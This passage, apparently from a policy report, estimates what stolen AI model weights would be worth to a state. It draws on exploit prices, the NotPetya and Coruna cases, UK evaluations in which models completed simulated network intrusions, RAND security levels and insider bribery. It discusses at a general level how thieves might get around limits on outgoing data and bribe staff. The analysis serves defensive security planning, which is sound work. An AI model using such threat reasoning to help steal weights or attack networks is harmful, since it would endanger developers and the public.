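For a state that starts without any exploit, the model also saves the cost of the first purchase. Over a six-month lead, ignoring discounting, that state saves $5.36 million when exploits last 6.9 years but only $0.90 million when they last three months. Once the first purchase is counted, shorter exploit lives never raise the total saving under the formula, however long the lead. They raise it only for a state that already has the access and would otherwise pay to keep it.

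### How long the lead lasts

For most states, the most likely alternative to stealing a model is using an open-weight model, which anyone can download. The thief's lead lasts until an open-weight model is equally good.

Cheng and colleagues predicted in May 2026 that models as capable as Mythos Preview would become widely available within 6 to 12 months. On one measure, this took three months. The Chinese company Z.ai released the open-weight GLM-5.3 in August, and it completed browser-engine exploits in 12% of 410 attempts, against 14% for Mythos Preview, in a comparison by Anthropic that Lbath and colleagues cite. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), found a similar delay for the previous version, judging that GLM-5.2, released in June, had cyber capabilities like those of Opus 4.6, released in February.

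Broader measures give somewhat longer lags. Lbath and colleagues found that open-weight models were about 8 months behind on twelve security benchmarks, with a range of 5.4 to 10 months. They also cite estimates of 4 to 7 months from the UK AI Security Institute and the research group Epoch AI. On real software, documented use of open-weight models came 10 to 14 months after the first system of any kind showed the same level of skill. Lbath and colleagues treat these delays as upper bounds, since people may use a model before anyone reports it. Six months is a reasonable middle value.

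The best developers keep improving their models, however. By August, Mythos Preview was no longer Anthropic's strongest model. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that GLM-5.3 completed 130 tasks in a six-hour version of ExploitGym, while Mythos 5 completed 247. A state that stole Mythos 5 that month would still have benefited, but only from the model's advantage over GLM-5.3.

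A state could also open accounts with the developers and use their newest public models. *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (2026) reports that general-purpose models, without the security specialisation of Mythos, already find real flaws in operating system kernels, firmware, Windows drivers and web applications. The study covers only discovery, but XBOW's Chrome chain shows that public models can also help specialists write exploits.

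However, a state that uses an account remains under the developer's supervision. The developer may close the account, and may see which software the state is attacking or even the exploit itself. d'Antoine warns that an exploit found with an adversary's tool may become useless. A thief therefore also gains secrecy, which a comparison of the models' abilities leaves out.

Stolen weights are also useless without enough computing power to run them. Anthropic has not published the hardware that Mythos Preview needs, so its price list is the best available guide to the cost of running it. The thousand runs on OpenBSD cost under $20,000, or at most $20 each. At that rate, $10 million, a small expense for a state, would pay for at least half a million similar runs. But to finish them within six months, the state would need enough machines for more than 2,700 runs a day, and every week it spent getting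 the model to work would shorten the lead by a week.

### The middle case with a six-month lead

The middle case assumed 50 exploits a year at $500,000 each, or 25 during a six-month lead. With a cost of $70,000 per exploit, the model was worth $10.75 million. This table changes one assumption at a time:

| Change to the middle case | Value of the output | After production costs |
|---|---|---|
| None | $12.5 million | $10.75 million |
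| Two months of the lead go on getting the model to work | $8.3 million | $7.2 million |
| Each further exploit is worth 5% less | $7.2 million | $5.5 million |
| A downloadable model already gives 53% of the output | $5.9 million | $5.1 million |
| Every price falls by half | $6.25 million | $4.5 million |
| Mean life falls from 521 days to 3 months | $2.4 million | $0.7 million |

The 53% comes from the ExploitGym comparison between GLM-5.3 and Mythos 5, and using it here assumes that the same ratio would hold for usable exploits. The 5% and the halved price are invented. The last row values a fixed batch of 25 exploits, so it leaves out the possibility that a state would need more of them if they stopped working sooner.

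These changes can also compound. If a state can already make about 13 of the 25 exploits with a downloadable model, and it uses that model for its most valuable targets, the stolen model adds only the 12 least valuable exploits. With the 5% decline, those 12 are worth about $2.4 million, or $1.5 million after production costs, which is a seventh of the original estimate.

The better model might instead add exploits that weaker models cannot make. One extra phone chain that would have cost the state $5 million is worth more than the other 12 exploits combined. Stealing the model could therefore be worth $1 million or $10 million to such a state, depending largely on whether the hardest chains remain scarce and whether the model can make them.

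## What exploit prices leave out

A state that steals a cyber-capable model mainly wants what the exploits let it do, not to save on broker fees. The model can also help with parts of an attack other than writing exploits.

### The last exploit bought

Suppose a certain kind of exploit sells for $1 million, and a state wants to get into eight targets, each of which needs its own exploit. Access to the targets is worth $50 million, $20 million, $10 million, $5 million, $2 million, $1 million, $500,000 and $200,000 to the state. (These numbers are invented.) The state buys six exploits and stops, because the seventh would cost more than it is worth. It has paid $6 million for access worth $88 million. The price equals the value of the sixth exploit and is a fiftieth of the value of the first.

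A stolen model that made all eight exploits would be worth $6.7 million to this state before production costs, not $88 million. It would save the state the $6 million and add $700,000 from the last two targets, but the state would have had the rest of the benefit anyway. For a state that nobody would sell to, the same model would be worth $88.7 million, about 13 times as much.

Exploit sellers exclude some buyers, so prices reflect only the buyers they accept. According to Decipher's *Former US Defense Contractor Sentenced to Jail For Selling Exploits* (2026), Trenchant's tools were only for the US government and its allies, while Operation Zero has said it will sell only to customers outside NATO. If a state can buy from neither, prices in both markets leave out what it would pay.

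### From EternalBlue to NotPetya

Exploit prices are an even worse measure of victims' losses. The NSA kept EternalBlue, a Windows exploit, secret until the Shadow Brokers published it in April 2017, a month after Microsoft had released a patch. The WannaCry attack used it in May and the NotPetya attack in June.

In February 2018, the White House blamed Russia for NotPetya and said the attack caused "billions of dollars in damage across Europe, Asia and the Americas" (Insurance Journal, 2018). This estimate is very rough because the White House did not give a total or explain its method. It is unclear whether the billions include losses such as missed sales or only the cost of repairs.

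Narrower figures help check the estimate of NotPetya's total damage. Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018) reports that the shipping company Maersk alone lost $300 million, which is 12 times the NSA's known 2013 budget for buying vulnerabilities. It also cites an estimate by the security firm ESET that 80% of the damage was in Ukraine. If that share refers to money and Maersk's loss was part of the other 20%, the total was at least $1.5 billion. But the 80% may be closer to Ukraine's share of infected computers than to its share of the money lost, since a few multinationals can lose more than thousands of small firms.

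EternalBlue was only partly responsible for this damage. SmarterMSP, a trade publication, explains that the attackers first broke into the servers of M.E.Doc, an accounting program widely used in Ukraine, and sent out NotPetya as a software update. NotPetya then spread from machine to machine using both EternalBlue and Mimikatz, a free program from 2011 that extracts passwords from a computer's memory. The passwords let it into machines that had been patched against EternalBlue. Nobody knows how much damage NotPetya would have done without EternalBlue.

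Russia also did not gain what the victims lost. The White House described NotPetya as part of an effort to destabilise Ukraine, and closing Maersk's ports around the world presumably did little to further that aim. The possibility that one of a stolen model's exploits might cause another NotPetya therefore doesn't justify adding billions of dollars to the model's value.

### Coruna's later users

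EternalBlue spread through a public leak, but in a more recent case several users apparently obtained the same tools privately. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) describes an iPhone exploit kit with 23 exploits in five full chains. The kit attacks when someone visits a malicious website, and it targets iOS versions released between September 2019 and December 2023.

Google saw three groups use the kit during 2025. In February, Google captured parts of an exploit chain used by a customer of a surveillance company. In the summer, it found the same kit hidden on many hacked Ukrainian websites, where a suspected Russian espionage group was using it against selected visitors. By the end of the year, criminals operating from China had put the kit on many fake finance websites. These sites attacked any vulnerable iPhone that visited and searched it for bank details and cryptocurrency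 wallet recovery phrases.

Google does not name the maker and calls the route between these users "unclear", though it suspects a market in second-hand exploits. Nextgov's *Treasury sanctions Russian firm* (2026) reports that, according to the US Treasury, the broker Operation Zero acquired eight tools stolen from an American company and resold them to "at least one unauthorized user". The Treasury's full statement, which the forum user digicat posted as *Treasury Sanctions Exploit Broker Network*, does not mention Coruna.

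The link between the two comes from press reports collected in Schneier on Security's *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked* (2026). Rocky Cole, a co-founder of the phone security firm iVerify, told WIRED that the code resembles modules that others have publicly attributed to the US government. Two former employees of Trenchant's parent company told TechCrunch anonymously that Trenchant had built at least part of the kit. Schneier infers that a Trenchant employee sold it to the Russian government.

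The anonymous accounts make Trenchant's involvement fairly plausible, but the evidence that Coruna leaked through Williams's sale to the broker Operation Zero is weaker. Prosecutors have never revealed what his eight items attacked. Coruna has 23 exploits, so it could include some of those items but cannot consist only of them. Google first saw the kit used by the surveillance company's customer, months before it saw the suspected Russian group use it. If the kit did come through Operation Zero, it is still unclear how that customer got it.

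Coruna shows how useful an exploit can be after its market price collapses. Crowdfense lists a one-click iPhone chain at $2.5 million to $3.5 million, so five current ones would list for $12.5 million to $17.5 million. But Coruna's chains were mostly for different generations of the software, so a buyer who wanted to attack updated phones would have paid full price only for the newest. By February 2025, more than a year had passed since Apple fixed the first flaw in the newest chain. A broker would presumably have paid very little for the kit by then, yet two more groups went on to use it. The criminals' version had modules for 18 apps, most of them cryptocurrency wallets. Google doesn't report how much the criminals stole.

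Someone who stole a model could repeat this pattern deliberately, using each new exploit quietly against a few important targets and passing it on once a patch appears. The price of a new exploit reflects the value of that quiet use, but may not include the value of its later use by others.

### What access to one target can yield

Suppose a government is about to spend $10 billion on fighter aircraft. If it could read the manufacturer's internal messages, it might learn the lowest price the company would accept and save 2%, or $200 million. The access loses this value once the contract is signed. Before then, if there is a 10% chance that the messages contain this information and that the government can act on it, access has an expected value of $20 million, four times the price of a $5 million phone exploit chain.

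These numbers are invented because real ones are not public. They can't be inferred from market prices either, since the buyer will not tell a broker what the exploit is for, so the broker cannot charge based on its intended use. The government also cannot sell its advantage in the negotiation to anyone else. A price list has one figure for an iPhone chain, whether the buyer wants to read a head of state's messages or a minor official's. The FBI's $900,000 iPhone purchase is a rare case where urgency seems to have affected the price.

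Military uses depend even more on timing. Access to an enemy's air-defence network might be worth little for years, a great deal in the first hours of a war, and nothing once the operators notice it. The survival formula assumed a steady yearly use value, which suits long-term spying better than this. If an exploit has a single use worth *G* at a date *t* years away, its worth today is

$$w = G\,e^{-(\lambda + r)t}$$

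An exploit has a 75% chance of still working in two years if its mean life is RAND's 6.9 years, but a 25% chance if it is the 521 days for exploits that BUSBY built from purchased flaws. A state that plans to use its exploit once, at a date the enemy may choose, therefore runs a serious risk that the exploit will have stopped working by then.

A model reduces that risk if it can produce a replacement before the state needs it. This ability may be the model's greatest military value, and an average price per exploit does not capture it. But the state would also have to get the replacement into the enemy's network, which might be much harder in a crisis than in peacetime.

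### After the break-in

An exploit usually gets an attacker onto one machine, while the data they want may be on another. The attacker has to explore the network, steal passwords, move from machine to machine and take the data out, usually without anyone noticing. States employ people to do this work. Brokers do not sell it, although a spyware vendor may automate some of it on a phone.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network, called The Last Ones, to test whether models can steal data from a protected internal database. The attack takes 32 steps, which *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups into nine milestones, including reconnaissance, credential theft, movement between machines and reverse engineering. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it.

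In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. A newer version finished in 6 of 10 attempts in May, according to tokenfeed's *an ai just passed every cyberattack test britain could design*. With only ten attempts each, the difference could easily be chance. But the same account reports that the newer version also finished an industrial-control simulation in 3 of 10 attempts, which the April version had never done.

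The Last Ones is much easier than a real operation because the model starts with access to the network, faces no defenders, and incurs no penalty for setting off alerts. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own, but could not determine from the test whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

AISI has since built a harder network, Zero Energy, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted route in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, took it over in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Both models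 adapted during the attack by devising techniques and building or repairing their own tools, which the buyer of a finished exploit has to do itself.

Several conditions helped the models. A mistake in the network's router gave them more internal access than AISI intended, and AISI had turned off one of Windows' main password protections because it did not work well in the simulation. The network's machines had automatic protection, but nobody was watching for intruders. An official at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said the result was not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. He also thought it possible, perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British company networks unaided.

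Evasion may be the most important skill for an intelligence agency that wants to stay in a network for years, and the evidence of Astra's ability there is less impressive. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by the security firm Irregular from before the Zero Energy result, reports that the model succeeded in every network attack test but only 52% of evasion tests, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular also found that Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets.

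The work a model does after a break-in can be roughly valued by the labour it would save. Twenty hours at $250 an hour, Pesoli and colleagues' top rate, comes to $5,000 per network. A state with a way into 1,000 networks like The Last Ones would need 20,000 hours of staff time to attack them all, or ten people working for a year, at a cost of $5 million. A model that succeeded three times in ten would save $1.5 million of that, and one that always succeeded would save the full $5 million, before running costs. The middle case for a stolen model's exploits was $10.75 million, so at this scale the work after the break-in could increase the model's value by up to about half.

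Most states would save less than this, because few can already enter 1,000 networks they want to target. The first few dozen would be worth the most, and a state with competent hackers would have assigned people to those anyway, so a model would mostly add targets that had not been worth anyone's time. A model would matter more to a state with money and grievances but few skilled operators, which might otherwise run no such operations.

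### Cheaper ways in

There is a good argument that new exploits are worth less than all this suggests, because attackers often don't need them. NotPetya arrived in a software update, and the groups that used Coruna in 2025 were exploiting flaws that Apple had fixed. Incident data show much the same thing, although the two main sources differ on the proportions. Pesoli and colleagues cite both:

| How attackers first got in | Verizon, 2025 report | Mandiant, 2025 report |
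|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a vulnerability | 20% | 33% |
| Stolen or abused credentials | 22% | 16% |
| Phishing | 16% | 14% |

Mandiant, a Google-owned firm that investigates breaches, counts only cases where it could identify how the attackers got in. In both datasets, attackers used a vulnerability in at most a third of cases. Many of those vulnerabilities were already public, so the share of breaches that began with a zero-day is smaller. Both reports mostly describe attacks from 2024, before any model could write exploits as Mythos Preview does, and cheaper exploits could have raised the figures in the first row since then.

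The figures also cover only breaches that someone noticed, and criminals, who can move on to an easier victim, carried out many of them. An intelligence agency often has one particular target in mind, so an exploit is worth what it adds over the agency's next best way in. Suppose access to a ministry is worth $10 million and an exploit would succeed 90% of the time. If phishing would work 60% of the time, the exploit adds only $3 million. If the ministry's staff use hardware keys and phishing would work only 10% of the time, it adds $8 million. A failed phishing attempt may also warn the target, which makes the exploit worth somewhat more in both cases.

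The argument is therefore strongest for ordinary targets and weakest for the well-defended ones that agencies pay the most to reach. It also applies more to the value of an exploit than to the value of a model, because a thief who can get into a target with a stolen password has less use for the model's zero-days but can still have the model look for the password. Stealing credentials was one of the stages in AISI's simulation, and Anthropic's public models have built working exploits from published patches when their safeguards were off.

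## From a dollar value to a weight security requirement

A developer deciding how well to guard its weights might start with their value to a thief, since a state will presumably put more effort into stealing weights worth $500 million than weights worth $3 million. But the security requirement this method produces could fall almost anywhere in the range a developer might consider.

### The thief's break-even rule

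Let *p* be the chance that an attempt to steal the weights succeeds, *V* what the model is worth to the thief, and *C* the cost of the attempt, including any punishment the thief expects. A thief who cares only about the average return will go ahead if

$$pV > C, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad V > \frac{C}{p}$$

If an attempt to steal the weights costs $1 million and succeeds 20% of the time, the model has to be worth more than $5 million to the attacker for the attempt to be profitable on average. The developer can raise this threshold by making an attempt more expensive or less likely to succeed. Either doubling the cost or halving the chance of success raises it to $10 million.

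Some security measures also reduce *V*, such as a limit on how fast data can leave the data centre. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the scenario AI 2027, puts the weights of a leading model at about two terabytes. At a hypothetical limit of one megabit per second, copying them out would take about 185 days, by which time a thief's six-month lead would be gone.

The cost in the rule, *C*, is what the attempt adds to the thief's spending, which can be much less than the price of the tools. RAND criticises the common reasoning that an attack through Chrome must cost $500,000 because the exploit does. A state that already has the exploit and will use it again elsewhere pays far less for one more operation. A developer that takes *C* from a price list will therefore overestimate how safe its weights are.

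A low *p* also gives less protection if the thief can keep trying. Five independent attempts, each with a 20% chance of success, have a 67% chance of at least one success. If the first attempt was worth making, the next usually is too, until the lead dwindles or the developer learns from the failures.

### How much protection is worth buying

In 2002 Gordon and Loeb, in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, approached the problem from the defender's side. Let *v* be the chance that an attack succeeds without further protection, *L* the loss from a successful attack multiplied by the chance that someone attacks, and *z* the additional spending on security. Spending *z* reduces the chance of success from *v* to *S*(*z*, *v*). The firm chooses *z* to maximise

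$$[v - S(z,v)]\,L - z$$

For two broad families of the function *S*, the best *z* is never more than 1/*e*, or about 37%, of the expected loss *vL*.

One of these families shows where the 37% comes from. Suppose every additional dollar removes the same fraction *k* of the remaining risk. The expected loss after spending *z* is then $vLe^{-kz}$, and the sum of this loss and the spending is smallest when

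$$z^* = \frac{\ln(kvL)}{k}, \qquad \text{so that} \qquad \frac{z^*}{vL} = \frac{\ln x}{x} \quad \text{with } x = kvL$$

The ratio reaches its maximum of 1/*e* when *x* equals *e*. Protection isn't worth buying if it works poorly (*x* below 1), and a small amount is enough if it works very well. A developer with a 20% chance of a theft that would lose it $100 million has an expected loss of $20 million, so it should spend at most $7.4 million on protection.

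The model makes strong assumptions. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) describes it as static, with constant values for the threat, the vulnerability and the loss. The model also assumes that each additional dollar buys less security than the one before. According to *Investing in Cybersecurity*, Lelarge and Baryshnikov extended the 37% rule to many more kinds of *S*, while Willemson and Hausken found cases in which it fails.

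Weight security could easily be one of those cases. Suppose the expected loss is $100 million, an isolated data centre costing $60 million would remove nearly all of it, and anything cheaper would remove nothing. The developer should spend the $60 million, which is well above the supposed ceiling of $37 million.

The original model also leaves out how attackers respond. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) adds an attacker who weighs costs against gains, and finds that the level of protection given by the Gordon–Loeb model is then often too low. A defender may even do best to spend as much as the whole potential loss. This may be partly because, under the break-even rule, spending slightly too little leaves the theft worthwhile, while spending slightly more may prevent the attempt.

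Finally, *L* covers only the firm's own loss. *Measuring the performance of investments in information security startups* (2024) reports a later extension in which Gordon and others counted the damage to outsiders. Including that damage raises the best level of spending for society by at most 37% of the expected outside loss. If our developer expects to lose $20 million and everyone else expects to lose $1 billion, the ceiling on spending rises from $7.4 million to about $375 million.

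### RAND's attacker classes and security levels

Both calculations treat security as a quantity that one can buy by the dollar. RAND's 2024 framework instead describes five classes of attacker by operational capacity (OC) and a security level (SL) to match each:

| Class | Typical operation | People and time | Budget, up to | Matching level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur attempt | One person, several days | $1,000 | SL1 |
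| OC2 | Opportunistic attack by a professional | One capable person, several weeks | $10,000 | SL2 |
| OC3 | Cybercrime syndicate or insider | Ten professionals, several months | $1 million | SL3 |
| OC4 | Standard operation by a leading cyber-capable institution | 100 people, a year | $10 million | SL4 |
| OC5 | Top-priority operation by one of the most capable institutions | 1,000 people, several years | $1 billion | SL5 |

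Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report on protecting research methods, kept all five budgets unchanged.

Each budget covers a single operation, and money is only part of each definition. An OC4 attacker can intercept communications and has legal cover from a state, and an OC5 attacker has expertise years ahead of anything public. A criminal group with $10 million would have none of these.

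RAND says that a system at any of the first four security levels can "likely" stop the matching attackers, but that one could only plausibly claim this of an SL5 system.

To build the levels, RAND listed 38 methods of attack and asked experts how likely each class of attacker was to succeed with each method against an ordinary technology company. The lowest score meant a chance of up to 20%, and RAND generally assigned a defence to the lowest level whose attackers scored higher. 20% is therefore a reasonable figure to try in the break-even rule, although RAND's scores are for one step towards the weights and the rule uses the chance of completing the whole theft.

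### Three valuations and three security levels

The first estimate of the model's worth had low, middle and high cases of $3.25 million, $25 million and $500 million for a year's output. Multiplying each by 20% gives the most a thief could spend on an attempt and still break even on average:

| Value of the model | Expected gain | Smallest class whose budget covers it | Matching level |
|---|---|---|---|
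| $3.25 million | $0.65 million | OC3 | SL3 |
| $25 million | $5 million | OC4 | SL4 |
| $500 million | $100 million | OC5 | SL5 |

Because the classes are broad, each of the three cases stays in the same class if the 20% chance is replaced with any value between 4% and 30%. The cases also stay in their classes after allowing for production costs and a six-month lead, which reduces the expected gains to about $185,000, $2.15 million and $49 million. The valuation is still so uncertain that it spans three classes.

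People who had worked on RAND's framework estimated in an Institute for Progress essay that full-scale SL5 data centres would cost tens of billions of dollars. Under the Gordon–Loeb rule, spending even $10 billion on protection makes sense only if the expected loss is at least $27 billion. With a 20% chance of theft, that means a theft would have to cause a loss of about $136 billion. Some of the money would presumably buy computing capacity that developers want anyway, so the threshold may be lower, but no valuation based on exploits comes near it.

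RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* lists limited connectivity and fixed software among the constraints of its SL5 design. These constraints slow research, and a developer would have to count that slowdown as part of *z*, along with the money spent on security.

A thief could do more with the weights than sell or replace exploits. If those were the only uses, it would be reasonable to drop the $500 million case as unproven. The remaining range of $1 million to a few tens of millions would then point to SL3 or SL4, and SL5 would look like a waste of money.

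### What the thief and the developer each leave out

A theft doesn't have to be profitable for a state to attempt it. RAND cites a US Defense Department budget of at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations in 2020, and alleged North Korean spending of about $400 million to $800 million. Agencies with such budgets choose operations by the advantage each would bring. RAND also estimates that the most capable states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year. For such a state, an attempt on a leading AI developer would be routine.

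*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) adds that states may want either to acquire the most advanced AI or to prevent rivals from having it. The break-even rule can cover these motives if *V* includes everything the state wants, but exploit prices then measure only a small part of *V*.

The weights are useful for more than exploits, because a state that would otherwise train its own model saves the cost of training. GPT-4, an old model, reportedly cost $78 million to train. At a 20% chance of success, saving that amount is an expected gain of $15.6 million, which exceeds the OC4 budget. The saving is much smaller for a state that can download a model almost as good, or that would never have trained one. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that weights can also reveal some of the methods that produced them, which would help a state with its own AI programme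 train later models.

AI research may eventually be a model's most valuable use. Thiergart and colleagues designed their standard mainly for a developer close to automating its own research. They argue that at that stage, a model's economic value comes increasingly from research it does inside the company, more than from paying customers. A state that stole such a model could use it to build better ones, so its lead might grow, whereas the exploit valuation assumes it shrinks.

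The developer's calculation leaves out most of the harm, because other people suffer it. IFP gives the example of a foreign state that plants hidden access in an AI system for use in a future war. This doesn't affect the company's profits in peacetime, so the company has little commercial reason to pay to prevent it. Competition weakens that reason further, since a company that spends heavily on security may fall behind rivals that don't.

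Other industries have had the same problem. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) examined seven American security regimes in sectors including nuclear power, chemicals and health care. Federal agencies and industry groups had created these regimes because they believed market forces alone would not produce enough security. Of the options they compare for AI, the researchers expect government-enforced standards to protect best against states but to impose the highest costs on developers. Even with a perfect estimate of the developer's private loss, someone would still have to choose among these options, because the estimate would omit the public's loss.

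Another reason to protect a model more than the average loss suggests is that a developer cannot recall a stolen copy. If the security proves excessive after six months, the developer can relax it, having lost some money and speed.

The developer may also be unable to improve its security quickly. Thiergart and colleagues concentrate on measures that developers must plan years ahead, such as buildings and specialised hardware. They aim to make it possible by 2028 or 2029 for a developer to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. But a model's lead may last only six months, so the developer has to start work on the protection before it has the model, and a valuation of the finished model comes too late to inform that decision.

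The mean is also a poor guide when a few outcomes are extreme. Suppose a developer thinks its model is probably worth $4 million to the most interested state, with a 9% chance that it is worth $50 million and a 1% chance that it is worth $5 billion because it would decide a war. The mean is $58.1 million, of which the 1% case contributes $50 million. If an attempt to steal the model has a 20% chance of success, a value of $4 million would justify an OC3 operation, the mean would justify a modest OC5 operation, and a value of $5 billion would justify spending the entire $1 billion OC5 budget.

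The thief may know which of these cases is true, while the developer does not. A state with a use for the model worth $5 billion will decide whether to steal it on that basis, whatever the average state would pay. Security that deters states with ordinary uses for the model is little help against a state with a far more valuable use.

### The price of an insider

A bribe can make theft much cheaper than these values suggest, because the thief only has to pay the insider's price, not what the weights are worth. Williams received $1.3 million for eight components, although he estimated that two of them alone were worth about $35 million to his employer.

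RAND's experts thought that bribery had a 60% to 80% chance of working for OC3 and OC4 attackers, and more than 80% for OC5. These chances assume a company with only basic security, and success means that the insider brings the attacker closer to the weights. As a rough illustration, suppose that a bribe of $1.3 million gives a 70% chance of completing the theft. The model then has to be worth only

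$$\frac{\$1.3\text{ million}}{0.7} \approx \$1.86\text{ million}$$

for the thief to break even. Even the lowest of the three valuations exceeds this.

Stealing a leading model's weights is harder in one respect than stealing the code Williams sold, because the weights take up terabytes and the code was small. A developer that limits how fast data can leave has a good chance of noticing the copying. However, an insider with enough authority, such as a general manager like Williams, might get around the limit.

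The risk of a compromised insider therefore depends heavily on how many people have access. In April 2025, Dean assumed that around 1,000 employees at leading American developers could interact with model weights in their daily work, and that about 0.5% of staff with access to research secrets were passing information to a foreign state. If the same rate applied independently to each person with access to the weights, the chance of at least one compromised insider would be 99% among 1,000 people, 39% among 100 and about 10% among 20. The 0.5% is a guess loosely based on spies in the Manhattan Project, but cutting access from 1,000 people to 20 would reduce the risk at any plausible rate.

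Requiring two people for every sensitive operation helps too. If one employee in ten would accept a bribe, two chosen independently would both accept one time in a hundred, and anyone the attacker approaches might report it to the security team. Thiergart and colleagues require two authorised people in areas that hold protected systems, and joint approval for critical operations on the weights. They are unsure whether a private company can vet its staff well enough for SL5 without government help.

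These measures address the thief's cheapest route and don't require an accurate *V*. A developer that spent the same money on defences against zero-days might leave that route open.

### What developers use instead of a price

Developers generally set security requirements according to what a model can do, which doesn't require estimating what a thief would pay for it. RAND describes developers' safety policies as matching a model's capabilities and risks to a set of safeguards, often by naming the attackers the safeguards should stop.

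Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model that reaches the High capability level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. The cyber criteria concern the attacks a model can carry out, not their market price.

The framework does include a dollar figure in its definition of severe harm, which is the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. This figure measures damage to society and sets the scope of the policy, but it is not an estimate of any particular model's value. On the Gordon–Loeb calculation above, SL5 data centres begin to make economic sense at roughly this scale of loss.

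The 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy also used capability thresholds. A model that could significantly help someone make biological weapons, for example, required stronger weight security. That standard was meant to stop most attackers, but not states that specifically targeted the company. Like OpenAI's framework, the policy did not base security requirements on what the weights would sell for. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy, so the current requirements may differ.

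Someone still has to choose how much protection a model gets once it crosses a capability threshold. IFP complained in an essay that Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help cause mass casualties, and that OpenAI had made no concrete security commitments even for models that made chemical or biological terrorism significantly more likely. SL2 is not designed to stop criminal syndicates or insiders, so a very dangerous model could cross DeepMind's threshold and still be weakly protected. Both companies may have changed their plans since the essay appeared.

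The draft SL5 standard from Thiergart and colleagues has a similar structure. Version 0.1, from March 2026, protects "covered models", defined as models that pass capability thresholds set by the developer. The definition has no minimum dollar value. The dollar amount in the threat model is the OC5 attacker's budget of up to $1 billion.

For covered models, the standard requires a network with no outside connections. Inside it, the systems that handle the weights sit in separate enclaves, which run only approved code. A physical limit on outgoing data is supposed to prevent theft of the weights even if the other defences fail. Any transfer above that limit has to leave on encrypted storage devices. This might make it impossible to train one model across several sites, and the standard leaves open whether developers can find a way around that problem.

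The standard specifies what a developer needs to build for SL5, but the developer still has to decide whether a model needs that level of security. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues likewise describe what each level of protection would require and leave organisations to judge whether it is worth the cost. Capability thresholds suit that judgement better than exploit prices because they can cover weapons, research and surveillance. But they depend on how well the developer tests its models, and the developer has a commercial interest in the results.

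### Where the valuation still helps

The valuation can rule out security levels that are too low. A thief with an OC2 budget of $10,000 and a 20% chance of success breaks even if the model is worth $50,000. One exploit at $162,500, the average of Williams's payments, would be worth $92,500 after subtracting the invented $70,000 production cost from the earlier estimates. SL2 is therefore inadequate for any model that would give a state even one exploit it would otherwise have bought at that price. Other uses of the weights would strengthen this conclusion.

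Dean judged in 2025 that weak protection against insiders was holding companies like OpenAI and Anthropic to about SL2. If that is still true of any leading developer, its security is too weak even under the most cautious valuation.

The valuation can also compare two models more reliably than it can price either one. If their exploits are worth about the same and cost about the same to make, the uncertain price cancels out:

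$$\frac{V_1}{V_2} \approx \frac{N_1 T_1}{N_2 T_2}$$

Here *N* is the number of usable exploits each model produces per year, and *T* is its lead time. A new model that produces twice as many exploits as an older one, with a lead of six months instead of one, is worth about 12 times as much to the thief. This comparison could help a developer decide which model should get scarce secure hardware first, and when to relax security because anyone can download an equally good model. The comparison fails if the new model can make exploit chains for phones and the old one can't, because the two models' exploits would have very different prices.

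The valuation is probably most useful for checking the incentives of insiders. In the middle case, which assumes a six-month lead and subtracts production costs, the stolen model was worth $10.75 million. A state with a 70% chance of success could offer an insider up to $7.5 million and still break even. At an assumed salary of $300,000, this is 25 years' pay. If the model were worth only a third as much, the bribe could still exceed eight years' pay. This estimate is precise enough for a developer to decide that no single employee should be able to copy the weights.
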